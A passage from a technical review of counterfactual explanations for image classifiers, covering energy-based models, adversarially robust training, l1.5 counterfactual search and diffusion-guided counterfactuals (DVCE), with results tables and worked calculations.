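An idea from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, makes this less mysterious. A network produces a raw score f_c(x) for each class c and turns these into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Grathwohl and colleagues read the same numbers as an unnormalised density over images and labels together:

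p(x, c) = exp(f_c(x)) / Z, and so p(x) = Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) / Z,

where Z is an unknown constant. The energy of an image is E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)), so a low energy means a high density. Dividing p(x, c) by p(x) gives back the usual class probabilities, so nothing about the classifier has changed.

If one image has raw scores of 2 for "horse" and 0 for "zebra", and another has scores of 12 and 10, the classifier gives both an 88% probability of "horse". Under the new reading, though, the second image has a density e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as high. Ordinary training fixes only the differences between the scores and leaves their common level free. The same freedom would let someone hide a face in the gradients without changing a prediction. An ordinary classifier therefore defines a density, but there is no reason to expect that density to be a good one.

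If the density implied by the classifier were accurate, the gradient of the logit f_c would equal ∇ log p(x | c), the gradient of the log-density of images of class c. One network would then provide both the image prior and the evidence for the class, which classifier guidance gets from two separate models.

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a classifier that also models the density of images, which they called a Joint Energy-based Model, or JEM. Besides minimizing the usual classification loss, they trained it to assign higher density to real images and lower density to images generated by following its own gradient with added noise. They point out that adversarial training is similar. Both use gradients to find an input that strongly activates some output, then adjust the weights to weaken that effect.

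The similarity shows in JEM's results on CIFAR-10, where it was considerably more robust than an ordinary network despite not being trained on attacks. It was still less robust than adversarially trained networks against many attack budgets. The researchers also started from noise and changed the image until the network gave "car" a probability above 90%. The resulting images were unstructured noise for the ordinary network and unrealistic with some structure for an adversarially trained one, while those for JEM had visible features of a car. But JEM was hard to train, as runs regularly diverged and had to be restarted with different settings.

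The energy-based reading also covers a case that Theorem 1 leaves out. The theorem is about gradients at images on the manifold, but generating an image takes dozens of steps, and on a curved manifold each step along the tangent ends slightly off it. For example, starting on a circle of radius 1, 60 tangent steps of length 0.1 lead to a distance of √(1 + 60 × 0.01), or about 1.26, from the centre. A model that is merely insensitive to off-manifold changes would never correct this drift, but one whose raw scores behave like the logarithm of a density would, because its gradient off the manifold points back towards real images.

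### One network that classifies and generates

If adversarial training is already close to learning a density, one could try to use it for that purpose directly. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, do so with a method called Dual Adversarial Training, which they first presented in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025). They add up two losses. The first is that of ordinary adversarial training. For the second, they start from images unrelated to the dataset, take T gradient steps that lower each image's energy, and train the network to tell the results from real images:

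L = −average of log s(−E(x)) over real images − average of log(1 − s(−E(x))) over generated ones,

where s is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The logistic function levels off at both ends, so extreme energies hardly affect the weights. That keeps training stable, and none of the runs diverged. The price is that the network learns where real images lie but not how common each kind is. In the ideal solution every real image has the same energy, and the raw scores are the log-probabilities of the classes.

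The table compares the results with those of earlier methods. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under attacks with an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | dual, T = 40 | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | dual, T = 50 | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |
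| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | adversarial | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | dual, T = 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | dual, T = 30 | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 |

The second loss makes the generated images much more realistic and barely affects robustness when T is small. More steps improve the images further but reduce accuracy, and on ImageNet the reduction is large. A bigger, more modern network, ConvNeXt-Large, did better on every measure. It reached 75.78% clean accuracy, 56.40% robust accuracy and an FID of 3.29, compared with 4.59 for the classifier-guided diffusion model of Dhariwal and Nichol. Newer generators do better still, with FIDs as low as 1.73. Before the second stage of training, the same network had a robust accuracy of only 33.38%, but this comparison overstates the method's benefit because the original network had trained against l-infinity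 attacks and the test used l2 attacks.

Yin and colleagues also made counterfactuals and computed their FID against real images of the target class, so a method can't score well by returning the original image. Their network reached a confidence of about 0.89 in the target class with a budget of 4 and an FID of 25.53. The robust classifier that Augustin and colleagues introduced in 2020 needed a budget of 8 to reach the same confidence, and its FID was 43.18. Yin and colleagues' counterfactuals are therefore closer to the original and more realistic. The researchers call them more faithful, by which they mean faithful to how the class looks, not to the reasons for the classifier's decision.

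*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) starts from the observation that adversarial examples tend to lie near the edge of the data distribution or outside it, where the energy is high. It proposes training that narrows the energy gap between an attacked image and its clean original. This fits the account of Srinivas and colleagues, in which the harmful changes are those that lead off the manifold.

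### Does alignment make a classifier robust?

All the work above goes from robustness to readable gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the opposite direction. They trained classifiers to have aligned gradients without ever showing them an attacked or noisy image, and then attacked them. Their loss was

classification loss + λ · Σ_c [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g(x, c))],

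where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and g(x, c) is the direction in which the gradient for class c ought to point.

Nobody knows the right g, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three point from x towards an image representing the class: an arbitrary training image from the class, the average of all its training images, or the one nearest to x. The fourth uses a diffusion model's scores. Rearranging the formula for classifier guidance gives ∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x), so they subtracted the score without a label from the score for the class. They used a medium noise level because the two scores hardly differ at low noise and depend little on the particular image at high noise.

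On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 gave these results against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

| Training | Clean images | l2 attack of 0.5 | l-infinity attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| aligned with one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| aligned with class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| aligned with nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
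| aligned with diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| adversarial, l2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| adversarial, l-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Alignment thus produced a good deal of robustness, but it lowered clean accuracy more than adversarial training did. With diffusion scores, the network was more accurate than the l2 adversarially trained one when the l2 attack was twice as large (30.43% compared with 18.81%). On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, its accuracy under l2 attack was 65.96%, compared with 46.04% for adversarial training. Adversarial training is known to need a lot of data, which probably explains part of this gap. On CIFAR-100 the two methods were about equal. Adding the alignment loss to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy under l2 attack from 57.41% to 62.66% and clean accuracy from 83.04% to 84.59%.

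It is less clear that human-like gradients caused the robustness. A person probably wouldn't make a photograph more frog-like by moving it towards one arbitrary picture of a frog, yet training on such directions raised accuracy under l2 attack from zero to 46.63%. These directions change very smoothly from one image to the next, so a network that imitates them may become robust because its gradient is smooth, with readability as a by-product. Diffusion scores gave better results, which suggests that the content of the directions matters too, but the experiments don't separate its effect from that of smoothness.

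Ganz and colleagues also found that a larger λ made gradients look more aligned and networks more robust, and they describe the connection as bidirectional. That seems right as a general tendency, but neither property guarantees the other. Alignment concerns the gradient's direction, so a classifier's gradient can be perfectly aligned and still be large enough for a small change along the manifold to flip the decision. Conversely, the excessively robust networks of Srinivas and colleagues resist every kind of change, including changes that should alter the class, and their gradients are no longer readable.

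## How is a counterfactual image made from a robust classifier alone?

If a classifier's gradients are readable, a targeted attack on the classifier can produce a counterfactual image. This method needs no image prior, but it requires choosing how to train the classifier, how to measure the size of a change and how large a change to allow. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from one group at the University of Tübingen, in a 2020 paper on training and a 2022 paper on distances.

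### Training on images of no known class

In 2020 Augustin and colleagues proposed a training method called RATIO, short for Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution. "In-distribution" images are the labelled training images. "Out-distribution" images, called foreign images below, belong to none of the classes the network is learning. The objective has one term for each kind:

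minimise over θ: average over labelled images x of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λ · average over foreign images z of [ max over δ of L(θ, z + δ, uniform) ].

The term for labelled images is ordinary adversarial training. In the term for foreign images, "uniform" means the network should give every class the same probability, which is 10% each on CIFAR-10. The loss for these images is the negative log-probability averaged over the classes. It equals 2.30 when all ten probabilities are equal and 4.15 when the network gives one class 91% and the other nine 1% each. Because of the inner maximum, the network also has to keep its probabilities close to equal for every image within a set distance of z.

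On CIFAR-10, the foreign images came from a collection of 80 million tiny photographs of all kinds. The l2 budget was 1 around foreign images and either 0.25 or 0.5 around labelled ones. The number in a model's name, such as RATIO-0.25, is the budget for labelled images.

A network has to be trained to give low confidence on foreign images, because it must divide 100% of the probability among its classes even for an object it has never seen, and it often gives most of it to one class. Training on foreign images without attacking them lowers this confidence, but an attack can raise it again. After such training, a test image received a higher confidence than an attacked foreign image in only 8.7% of comparisons, compared with 84.3% for RATIO-0.25. Low confidence on foreign images matters for counterfactuals because an image halfway between a dog and a cat is foreign too, and the search has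 to pass through many such images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | l2 attack of 0.5 | Mean confidence on foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| adversarial, 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| adversarial, 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| attacks on foreign images only | 94.1% | 52.3% | 39.1% |
| RATIO-0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 31.9% |
| RATIO-0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

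RATIO-0.25 is as robust as adversarial training with twice the budget and 2.7 points more accurate on clean images. Even the network whose only attacked training images were foreign and unlabelled classified 52.3% of attacked test images correctly. Augustin and colleagues suggest that attacks on foreign images remove the influence of features that belong to no class, and that the additional images reduce overfitting, but they did not test these explanations separately. The benefit was less clear on CIFAR-100, where RATIO-0.25 was more robust than adversarial training with the same budget (42.4% against 37.3%) but less accurate on clean images (74.4% against 75.8%).

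The researchers search for a counterfactual within an l2 ball using 500 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. The target can also be the class the network already predicts, in which case the resulting image shows what would raise the network's confidence in that class.

The search was applied to images that all the networks had misclassified, once towards the correct class and once towards the wrong one. Pointed ears appeared for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. Besides chosen examples, the paper shows 48 images drawn at random from the 70 CIFAR-10 test images that every network got wrong, so readers can see typical results. Class features began to appear at an l2 distance of about 1, which on these small images typically changes each colour value by 5 steps out of 255.

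### Why confidence should wait for the features

Suppose a network's confidence in "cat" reaches 95% at a distance of 0.5, when the image has only a faint haze, and pointed ears appear at a distance of 2. A user who sees the image at distance 2 will conclude that the ears changed the decision, although it changed before they appeared. The image is misleading even though it is valid, close and realistic. If the confidence rises only as the ears appear, the image shows much more accurately what the network responds to.

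Before comparing networks on this point, Augustin and colleagues calibrated them by dividing each network's raw class scores by a constant, chosen so that, for example, predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. This does not change which class a network predicts. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with attacks on foreign images, including RATIO, needed the largest corrections, because training a network to have low confidence on foreign images also makes its confidence too low on real test images.

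When the starting images were foreign, the RATIO networks became confident on average only at fairly large distances from them, where class features could be present. Adversarially trained networks became confident much earlier, often before any feature was visible. The same was true of JEM, a network by Grathwohl and colleagues that models the density of images as well as classifying them. Grathwohl and colleagues had said that JEM doesn't confidently classify nonsense, but Augustin and colleagues could not confirm this.

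Around ordinary test images, however, RATIO and adversarial training behaved similarly, and their counterfactuals on CIFAR-10 were similar in quality. The best evidence that training on foreign images improves the counterfactuals comes from photographs of house numbers. There, RATIO-0.25 and adversarial training with the same budget were almost equally robust (64.8% and 63.0%), but the adversarially trained network produced strong distortions where RATIO produced digits.

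RATIO sometimes fails in the ways it is meant to prevent. For cars and trucks on CIFAR-10, the confidence can go from 0 to 1 while a person sees hardly any difference in the image. Starting from some foreign images, the confidence reaches 1 without any recognisable feature appearing. On CIFAR-100, the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man" often gave meaningless distortions, perhaps because the foreign images used in training included many people, so the training suppressed human features.

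On larger photographs from Restricted ImageNet, the search produced class features but often overlaid them on the original as a transparent layer, or added several dog heads instead of one dog. Augustin and colleagues attributed this to the l2 distance, which favours many small changes over a few large ones, and suggested replacing it with something more localised.

### Between scattered changes and coloured specks

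Boreiko and colleagues followed this suggestion in 2022. They compared distances of the form

‖δ‖_p = (Σ |δ_i|^p)^(1/p),

where δ_i is the change to pixel value i. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the l1 and l2 distances, and the researchers proposed p = 1.5.

For a linear classifier, p determines how the best perturbation divides its budget among pixel values. Each value i changes in proportion to |w_i|^(1/(p−1)), where w_i is the gradient at that value, as long as no value reaches the end of its range. The exponent is 1 for l2 and 2 for l1.5, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

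For example, an image might have 10,000 values on the object, where the gradient is 1, and 140,000 in the background, where it is 0.1. With l2, each background value changes a tenth as much as an object value, but there are 14 times as many of them, so 58% of the total change falls on the background. With l1.5, each background value changes only a hundredth as much, and the background's share drops to 12%. With l1, the background would not change at all, but the change would be spread unevenly over the object, because the search pushes the value with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then moves to the next until the budget runs out.

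The ImageNet results match this. In l2 counterfactuals, the background changed along with the object. In l1 counterfactuals, a few pixels took on extreme, unnatural colours, for example on a dung beetle. The l1.5 changes stayed mostly on the object without breaking up into specks.

They also measured this on 2,048 photographs in which another group had outlined the object. On average, only 57% of an l2 change lay within the outline. The region containing 95% of the change overlapped with the object by 0.05 for l1, 0.38 for l1.5 and 0.35 for l2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The advantage of l1.5 over l2 is small on this scale, though it can be large for single images. When the search turned a Samoyed into a Pomeranian, the changes were on average 2.85 pixels from the dog with l1.5 and 77.82 pixels with l2.

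### Auto-Frank-Wolfe

When a step takes the image outside the ball, projected gradient descent moves it back to the nearest point inside. For l2, this means shrinking the whole change by a common factor. For l-infinity, it means capping each value's change at the limit, and for l1 there is an efficient algorithm. A nearest point also exists for l1.5, but Boreiko and colleagues had no practical way to find it at every step.

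They therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which never leaves the ball. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient w of the target class's log-probability at the current image.
2. Among all images within the budget and with valid pixel values, find the image s that would be best if the classifier were linear with gradient w.
3. Move part of the way towards s, so that the new image is (1 − γ) times the current image plus γ times s.

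A ball and the set of valid pixel values are both convex, so any weighted average of two allowed images is also allowed.

The second part has an exact solution. Let r_i be how far pixel value i of the original can move in the direction of the gradient before it reaches 0 or 1. The best change is then

δ_i = sign(w_i) · min{ r_i, (|w_i| / (p·μ))^(1/(p−1)) },

where μ is a single number that makes the whole change fit the budget, and one can find it quickly by sorting. Earlier attacks based on Frank-Wolfe ignored the pixel limits at this point and cut off invalid values afterwards. Including the limits gave a small but consistent improvement.

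The "Auto" in the name refers to the step size, γ = M / (2 + √k) at step k. M starts at 2 and drops by a quarter whenever the search stops making enough progress, as judged by the same tests that Auto-PGD uses. Even if M stayed at 2, γ would fall to 0.2 by step 64. For each counterfactual, the search takes 75 steps from each of five random starting points and keeps the result with the highest log-probability.

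With 75 steps, Auto-Frank-Wolfe reached a higher average log-probability than every fixed schedule tested, and with 25 or 125 steps it came second. In an l2 ball, where Auto-PGD can also be used, Auto-PGD reached only slightly higher probabilities than Auto-Frank-Wolfe. The difference between l1.5 and l2 counterfactuals is therefore unlikely to come from Auto-Frank-Wolfe being a weaker search method than Auto-PGD.

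### Robustness in several distances at once

A classifier that resists l2 attacks may still be vulnerable to attacks in another norm. The robust ResNet-50 that Boreiko and colleagues started from classified 45.7% of images correctly under l2 attacks of length 2, but only 13.0% under l1 attacks of length 255. A counterfactual search with l1 or l1.5 can exploit this weakness to reach the target class with changes that mean nothing to a person.

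Multiple-norm fine-tuning reduces the problem. It briefly continues adversarial training of a robust network, here for three passes over the training data, with budgets of 255 in l1 and 4/255 in l-infinity. An l1 attack can change a few values a lot, while an l-infinity attack changes all of them a little. Attacks in l1.5 and l2 lie between these extremes, so a network robust to both extremes should also be robust to many of them.

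After one pass of fine-tuning, a ResNet-50 previously trained only against l-infinity attacks improved from 2.8% to 39.4% accuracy under l1.5 attacks and from 18.3% to 44.5% under l2 attacks, although the fine-tuning used neither. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 62.4% to 57.6%. For the l2-robust network, which had less to gain, clean accuracy fell only from 57.9% to 57.5%.

The table shows the FID of the l2-robust network's counterfactuals, averaged over ordinary test images and images from outside the normal data. The researchers chose the budgets so that confidence was usually high and the changes to the images were comparable in size. For example, the l1.5 changes had an average l2 length of 11.0, close to the 12 allowed for l2.

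| Network | l1, budget 400 | l1.5, budget 50 | l2, budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2-robust | 27.6 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| the same after fine-tuning | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

Fine-tuning improved the FID score, where lower is better, for all three distances, but l1.5 beat l2 only after fine-tuning, by less than a point. FID is therefore good evidence against l1 but weak evidence for l1.5 over l2. Even the ordinary ResNet-50 would look acceptable if tested only on ordinary test images, where its l1.5 counterfactuals scored 9.4 and the fine-tuned network's scored 6.9. On unusual images, the scores were 50.3 and 22.6.

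### What people thought of the images

Eighteen machine learning researchers, none of whom worked on counterfactuals, judged the l1, l1.5 and l2 versions of 94 images. For each image, they marked which versions were realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which had subtle but understandable changes. They could mark several versions or none.

| Judgement | l1 | l1.5 | l2 | p-value, l1.5 against l2 |
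|---|---|---|---|---|
| realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% | 0.02 |
| meaningful features | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% | 0.6 |
| subtle, yet understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% | 0.00005 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. By this measure, people found l1.5 more realistic and more subtle than l2, and about equally meaningful. The p-values are rough because the test assumes the two sets of answers are independent, but the same 18 people judged every version of the same images. But even for l1.5, people called fewer than four in ten counterfactuals realistic.

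### Which attacks should the classifier train against?

Boreiko and colleagues trained seven small networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the attack used during training. They then made l1.5 counterfactuals with each:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | FID, test images | FID, foreign images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, 0.1 | 91.6% | 16.3 | 46.9 | 31.6 |
| l2, 0.25 | 90.8% | 14.1 | 45.8 | 29.9 |
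| l2, 0.5 | 88.8% | 13.7 | 48.8 | 31.2 |
| l2, 0.75 | 84.8% | 12.9 | 51.6 | 32.2 |
| l2, 1 | 80.6% | 11.9 | 52.2 | 32.1 |
| l1, 12 | 87.1% | 13.6 | 48.9 | 31.2 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 82.8% | 22.9 | 65.2 | 44.0 |

Judged by eye, an l2 training budget of 0.1 was too small, budgets from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar images, and artefacts increased again at 1. This increase fits the account of Srinivas and colleagues that excessive robustness removes sensitivity to real differences between classes, as does the 11-point drop in clean accuracy. The average FID hardly reflects the problem because, beyond a budget of 0.25, the score from test images kept improving while the score from foreign images got worse, and the two trends nearly cancel. The evidence against very large training budgets is therefore mainly the visible artefacts and the lost accuracy.

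The type of attack mattered more than the budget. Training with l-infinity gave by far the worst scores, and on ImageNet it also did worse than l2 training (23.8 against 16.4). This is consistent with Santurkar and colleagues' earlier report that an l-infinity horse and zebra classifier failed. However, one pass of multiple-norm fine-tuning brought the l-infinity ImageNet network to 15.1, almost level with the fine-tuned l2 network.

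Among published CIFAR-10 classifiers, robust accuracy alone does not predict good counterfactuals. A network trained for stability under random noise classified 71.4% of images correctly under l2 attacks, yet its l2 counterfactuals contained few features of the target class. The most robust network, with 81.7% robust accuracy, had an average FID of 34.9 for l2 counterfactuals. Multiple-norm fine-tuning lowered its robust accuracy to 79.2% but improved the FID to 26.7. RATIO had the best FID, 19.1. This comparison may favour RATIO, since the foreign image that Boreiko and colleagues show as an example comes from the collection RATIO was trained on.

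### Budgets and unlike classes

A fixed budget works for some pairs of images and classes but not others. In l1.5, a budget of 100, twice the usual one, lets 1,000 pixel values move from one end of their range to the other, because 1,000^(2/3) = 100. Turning a white pixel pure yellow takes one such move, in the blue channel. The budget is enough to do this over an area of about 32 by 32 pixels, a small part of a 224 by 224 photograph. This is why Boreiko and colleagues could not turn a black and white football into a tennis ball.

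Other random examples failed less completely. A compass gained the digits of a digital watch but remained a compass, and a crutch appeared as a ghostly shape over a flagpole because the scene had no natural place for it. In the user study, one of the worst-rated images was an attempt to turn a paddle into a bearskin.

For this reason, the researchers mostly chose target classes from the same small group as the original, such as one fruit for another. On CIFAR-10, where the images are much smaller, the search could sometimes turn a ship into a cat. The researchers recommend letting users vary the budget and watch the image change. Adjusting one budget is still easier than tuning a diffusion-based method they tried, which needed different settings for each image.

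A counterfactual may look wrong because the budget is too small, because the classifier never learned the right features, or because it relies on a spurious feature, such as the watermark text that appeared in images of apples. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such images reveal flaws in the classifier rather than the method. That is fair for missing or spurious features, but not for the budget, which the user sets. The classifier's confidence helps distinguish these cases: successful counterfactuals typically reached 97% or more after calibration, while the tennis ball example stayed below 80%.

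### How accurate are robust classifiers now?

The fine-tuned ResNet-50 classified 57.5% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.0% for the same network with ordinary training. Later robust models have narrowed this gap. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a clean accuracy of 68.46% for the ImageNet model then leading RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The best model in *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for robust training, reached 75.05%.

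*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The robust models had an average clean accuracy of 73.1%, 8.5 points below the same architectures with ordinary training. The most robust model, based on the large transformer Swin-L, classified 78.8% of clean images correctly and 62.1% under attack. The best robust models are more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 of 2022, but ordinary classifiers have also improved, and the best one in the comparison reached 91.0%. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so these figures may miss later progress.

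All 30 models are ranked by their resistance to l-infinity attacks, and training against such attacks gave poor counterfactuals in the experiments above. Multiple-norm fine-tuning would probably improve the counterfactuals but lower accuracy somewhat further. The l2-robust ConvNeXt-Large of Yin and colleagues, with 75.78% clean accuracy, is a more direct sign that accurate classifiers can also produce good images.

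Greater accuracy and robustness don't guarantee that a classifier separates two classes where people would. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 images on which two of four robust classifiers disagreed. One of the four was a Swin-L with 79.7% clean accuracy. For each image, ten people from a pool of 60 chose between the two classifiers' answers. Each classifier agreed with them between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers can match each person's choice, so the average had to be 50%, and the result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

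Results from 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. These models agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues looked specifically for disagreements, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. But a counterfactual search also moves images away from ordinary photographs and across the border between two classes, where a feature that changes a robust classifier's prediction may not change a person's judgment.

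## How can a robust classifier and a diffusion model explain an ordinary classifier?

Searching for counterfactuals with a robust classifier explains only that classifier, but most classifiers in use are ordinary. In 2022, Augustin and colleagues published Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE), a method for explaining ordinary classifiers. It uses a diffusion model to keep the image natural and a robust helper classifier to turn the explained classifier's noisy gradient towards changes that people can see. If the explained classifier is robust, DVCE works without the helper.

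### Adding noise and removing it again

To keep most of the original photograph, DVCE doesn't start from pure noise. It adds noise to the photograph and has the diffusion model remove it again. The formula for adding noise reaches any noise level t in one step:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

Here x_0 is the photograph, ε is random noise with standard deviation 1, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. DVCE uses 200 noise levels and starts at level 100. At that level the rough layout of the photograph remains, but the model has to redraw the details and can change them.

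Augustin and colleagues chose this starting point by comparing example images made for an ordinary classifier, a Swin transformer. Starting at level 50 sometimes allowed too little change. In one example, a Siamese cat was changed into an Egyptian cat, and the classifier's confidence in the new class was 76% from level 50, compared with 99% from level 100 or 150. Level 100 seemed the best compromise between staying close to the original and showing the target class. Because the noise is random, a second run on the same photograph gives a slightly different counterfactual.

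The diffusion model comes from Dhariwal and Nichol and was trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. A model trained with labels could draw stripes because it was given the label "zebra", whether or not the explained classifier responds to stripes. Leaving out the labels reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the training photographs still include many zebras. Once faint stripes appear on a horse, the model may complete them without further guidance.

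### Estimating the clean image

An ordinary classifier has never seen images with this much noise, so its gradients on them are of little use. DVCE therefore gives it an estimate of the clean image. At each level the diffusion network estimates the noise, written ε_θ, and solving the formula above for x_0 gives

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t.

Suppose ᾱ_t is 0.25, so the photograph has a weight of 0.5 and the noise has a weight of 0.87. A pixel value of 0.6 with noise of 1.0 becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.87 × 1.0 = 1.17. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, the estimated clean value is (1.17 − 0.87 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.77. An error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.17 in the image. The same noise error causes a smaller image error at lower noise levels, so the classifier receives more accurate estimates as the process continues.

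*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2023 evaluation by another group, measured how much this step contributes. With the clean-image estimate, ConvNeXt, an accurate ordinary classifier, assigned 95% of its counterfactuals to the target class, compared with 37% when it received the noisy images. For a Swin transformer, the corresponding figures were 90% and 35%. The estimate made no difference for two classifiers whose training had included noisy or attacked images. Using the estimate also takes more computation, because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion network as well as the classifier.

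### Shifting the denoising step

In an unguided step, the diffusion model draws a slightly cleaner image from a bell curve with mean μ and variance Σ. Classifier guidance multiplies this curve by the classifier's probability for the target class. If the logarithm of that probability is roughly linear across the width of the curve, with gradient g, the product is another bell curve with the same variance. In one dimension, its exponent is −(x − μ)² / 2σ² + gx, which is largest at x = μ + σ²g. Guidance therefore only has to shift the mean by Σg.

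DVCE adds a term that pulls the image back towards the original:

new mean = μ + Σ · ‖μ‖ · (0.1 · c − 0.15 · d).

Here c is the gradient of the target class's log-probability, and d is the gradient of the l1 distance between the estimated clean image and the original. DVCE scales both to length 1 so that the right weights don't depend on how long the gradients are for a given image and classifier. This let Augustin and colleagues use weights of 0.1 and 0.15 throughout. They chose the distance weight by eye from values between 0.05 and 0.25, all of which produced features of the target class.

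The pull towards the original has a larger weight than the classifier's push. A rough calculation that ignores the passage through the diffusion network suggests why this works. The gradient of an l1 distance has the same size at every pixel value that differs from the original, so the pull is spread evenly over the 196,608 values of a 256 by 256 pixel image. The push is uneven, and exceeds the pull only where the classifier's gradient is more than 1.5 times its root-mean-square size across the image, so the change stays concentrated where the classifier responds most.

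The scaling keeps the push as strong at 99% confidence as at 10%, whereas the gradient of a log-probability normally shrinks as the probability approaches 1. As a result, DVCE's counterfactuals probably change the image more than is needed to change the classifier's decision. Augustin and colleagues also acknowledge that shifting the mean is accurate only if the guiding function has low curvature, which is hard to check when that function combines a classifier with a distance.

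The main alternative at the time was Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method by Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried (2022) that uses the same diffusion model as DVCE. Augustin and colleagues applied it to whole images to make counterfactuals and tried six settings. When they changed a weasel into a guinea pig, the classifier's confidence in the new class ranged from 5% to 97% depending on the setting. DVCE, with its fixed weights, reached at least 99% on this image and two others. One Blended Diffusion setting also reached at least 93% on all three, so these results don't prove that Blended Diffusion needs tuning for each image. The stronger objection is that the images classified with high confidence often had little in common with the originals, as when Blended Diffusion changed a dingo into a wolf.

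### Why the explained classifier can't do it alone

A diffusion model doesn't remove all adversarial noise. When Augustin and colleagues guided the diffusion model with the Swin transformer alone, a ladybird barely changed, yet Swin was 99% confident that it was a weevil. A ringlet butterfly also barely changed, and the confidence in "monarch" reached only 47%. Averaging the gradient over several altered copies of the image, as Blended Diffusion does, did not solve the problem. Adding a robust classifier made the changes visible and raised the confidence in "monarch" to 98%.

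*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* tested this on 300 photographs from six classes, each with a similar target class. The researchers made counterfactuals for ConvNeXt with and without the robust classifier's help, then ran other classifiers on them. Other classifiers should also recognize the target class in an image that really shows it, whereas an adversarial example mostly fools the classifier it was made for.

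| Classifier judging ConvNeXt's counterfactuals | Target class, no helper | Target class, with helper |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt itself | 83% | 95% |
| Swin transformer | 20% | 54% |
| UNet, trained on noisy images | 5% | 40% |
| AlexNet | 6% | 36% |
| robust ResNet-50 (the helper) | 1% | 28% |

The helper clearly makes a difference, but the counterfactuals are less convincing than Augustin and colleagues' examples suggest. Three of the four other classifiers, including the helper itself, still recognised the target class in fewer than half of the counterfactuals. When the explained classifier was the robust ResNet-50, the others recognised the target class in 66% to 76% of them. The researchers conclude that most of the images for ordinary classifiers are adversarial examples. However, other classifiers are an imperfect substitute for people and may not recognise the target class when the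 change is genuine but small.

### The cone projection

Using the helper's gradient in place of the explained classifier's would produce visible features, but the result would explain the helper. DVCE therefore limits how far the helper can turn each step. Let v be the explained classifier's gradient and w the helper's, both scaled to length 1. The cone around v contains every direction within an angle α of v, and DVCE sets α to 30°. If w lies inside the cone, DVCE uses it unchanged. If not, the method replaces it with the nearest point in the cone, in three steps:

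1. Subtract from w its part along v, and scale what remains to length 1. The result, n, is the direction in which the helper departs from the explained classifier.
2. Form the direction on the edge of the cone that is closest to w, which is u = cos α · v + sin α · n.
3. Project w onto the line through u. This gives ⟨u, w⟩ · u, where ⟨u, w⟩ is the sum of the products of their entries.

The calculation stays in the plane containing v and w, so two coordinates are enough. Let v be (1, 0) and let w be 60° away, at (0.5, 0.87). Subtracting the part of w along v leaves (0, 0.87), which normalizes to n = (0, 1). The edge of the cone is u = (0.87, 0.5), and ⟨u, w⟩ = 0.87 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.87. The projected gradient is therefore 0.87 × (0.87, 0.5), or about (0.75, 0.43).

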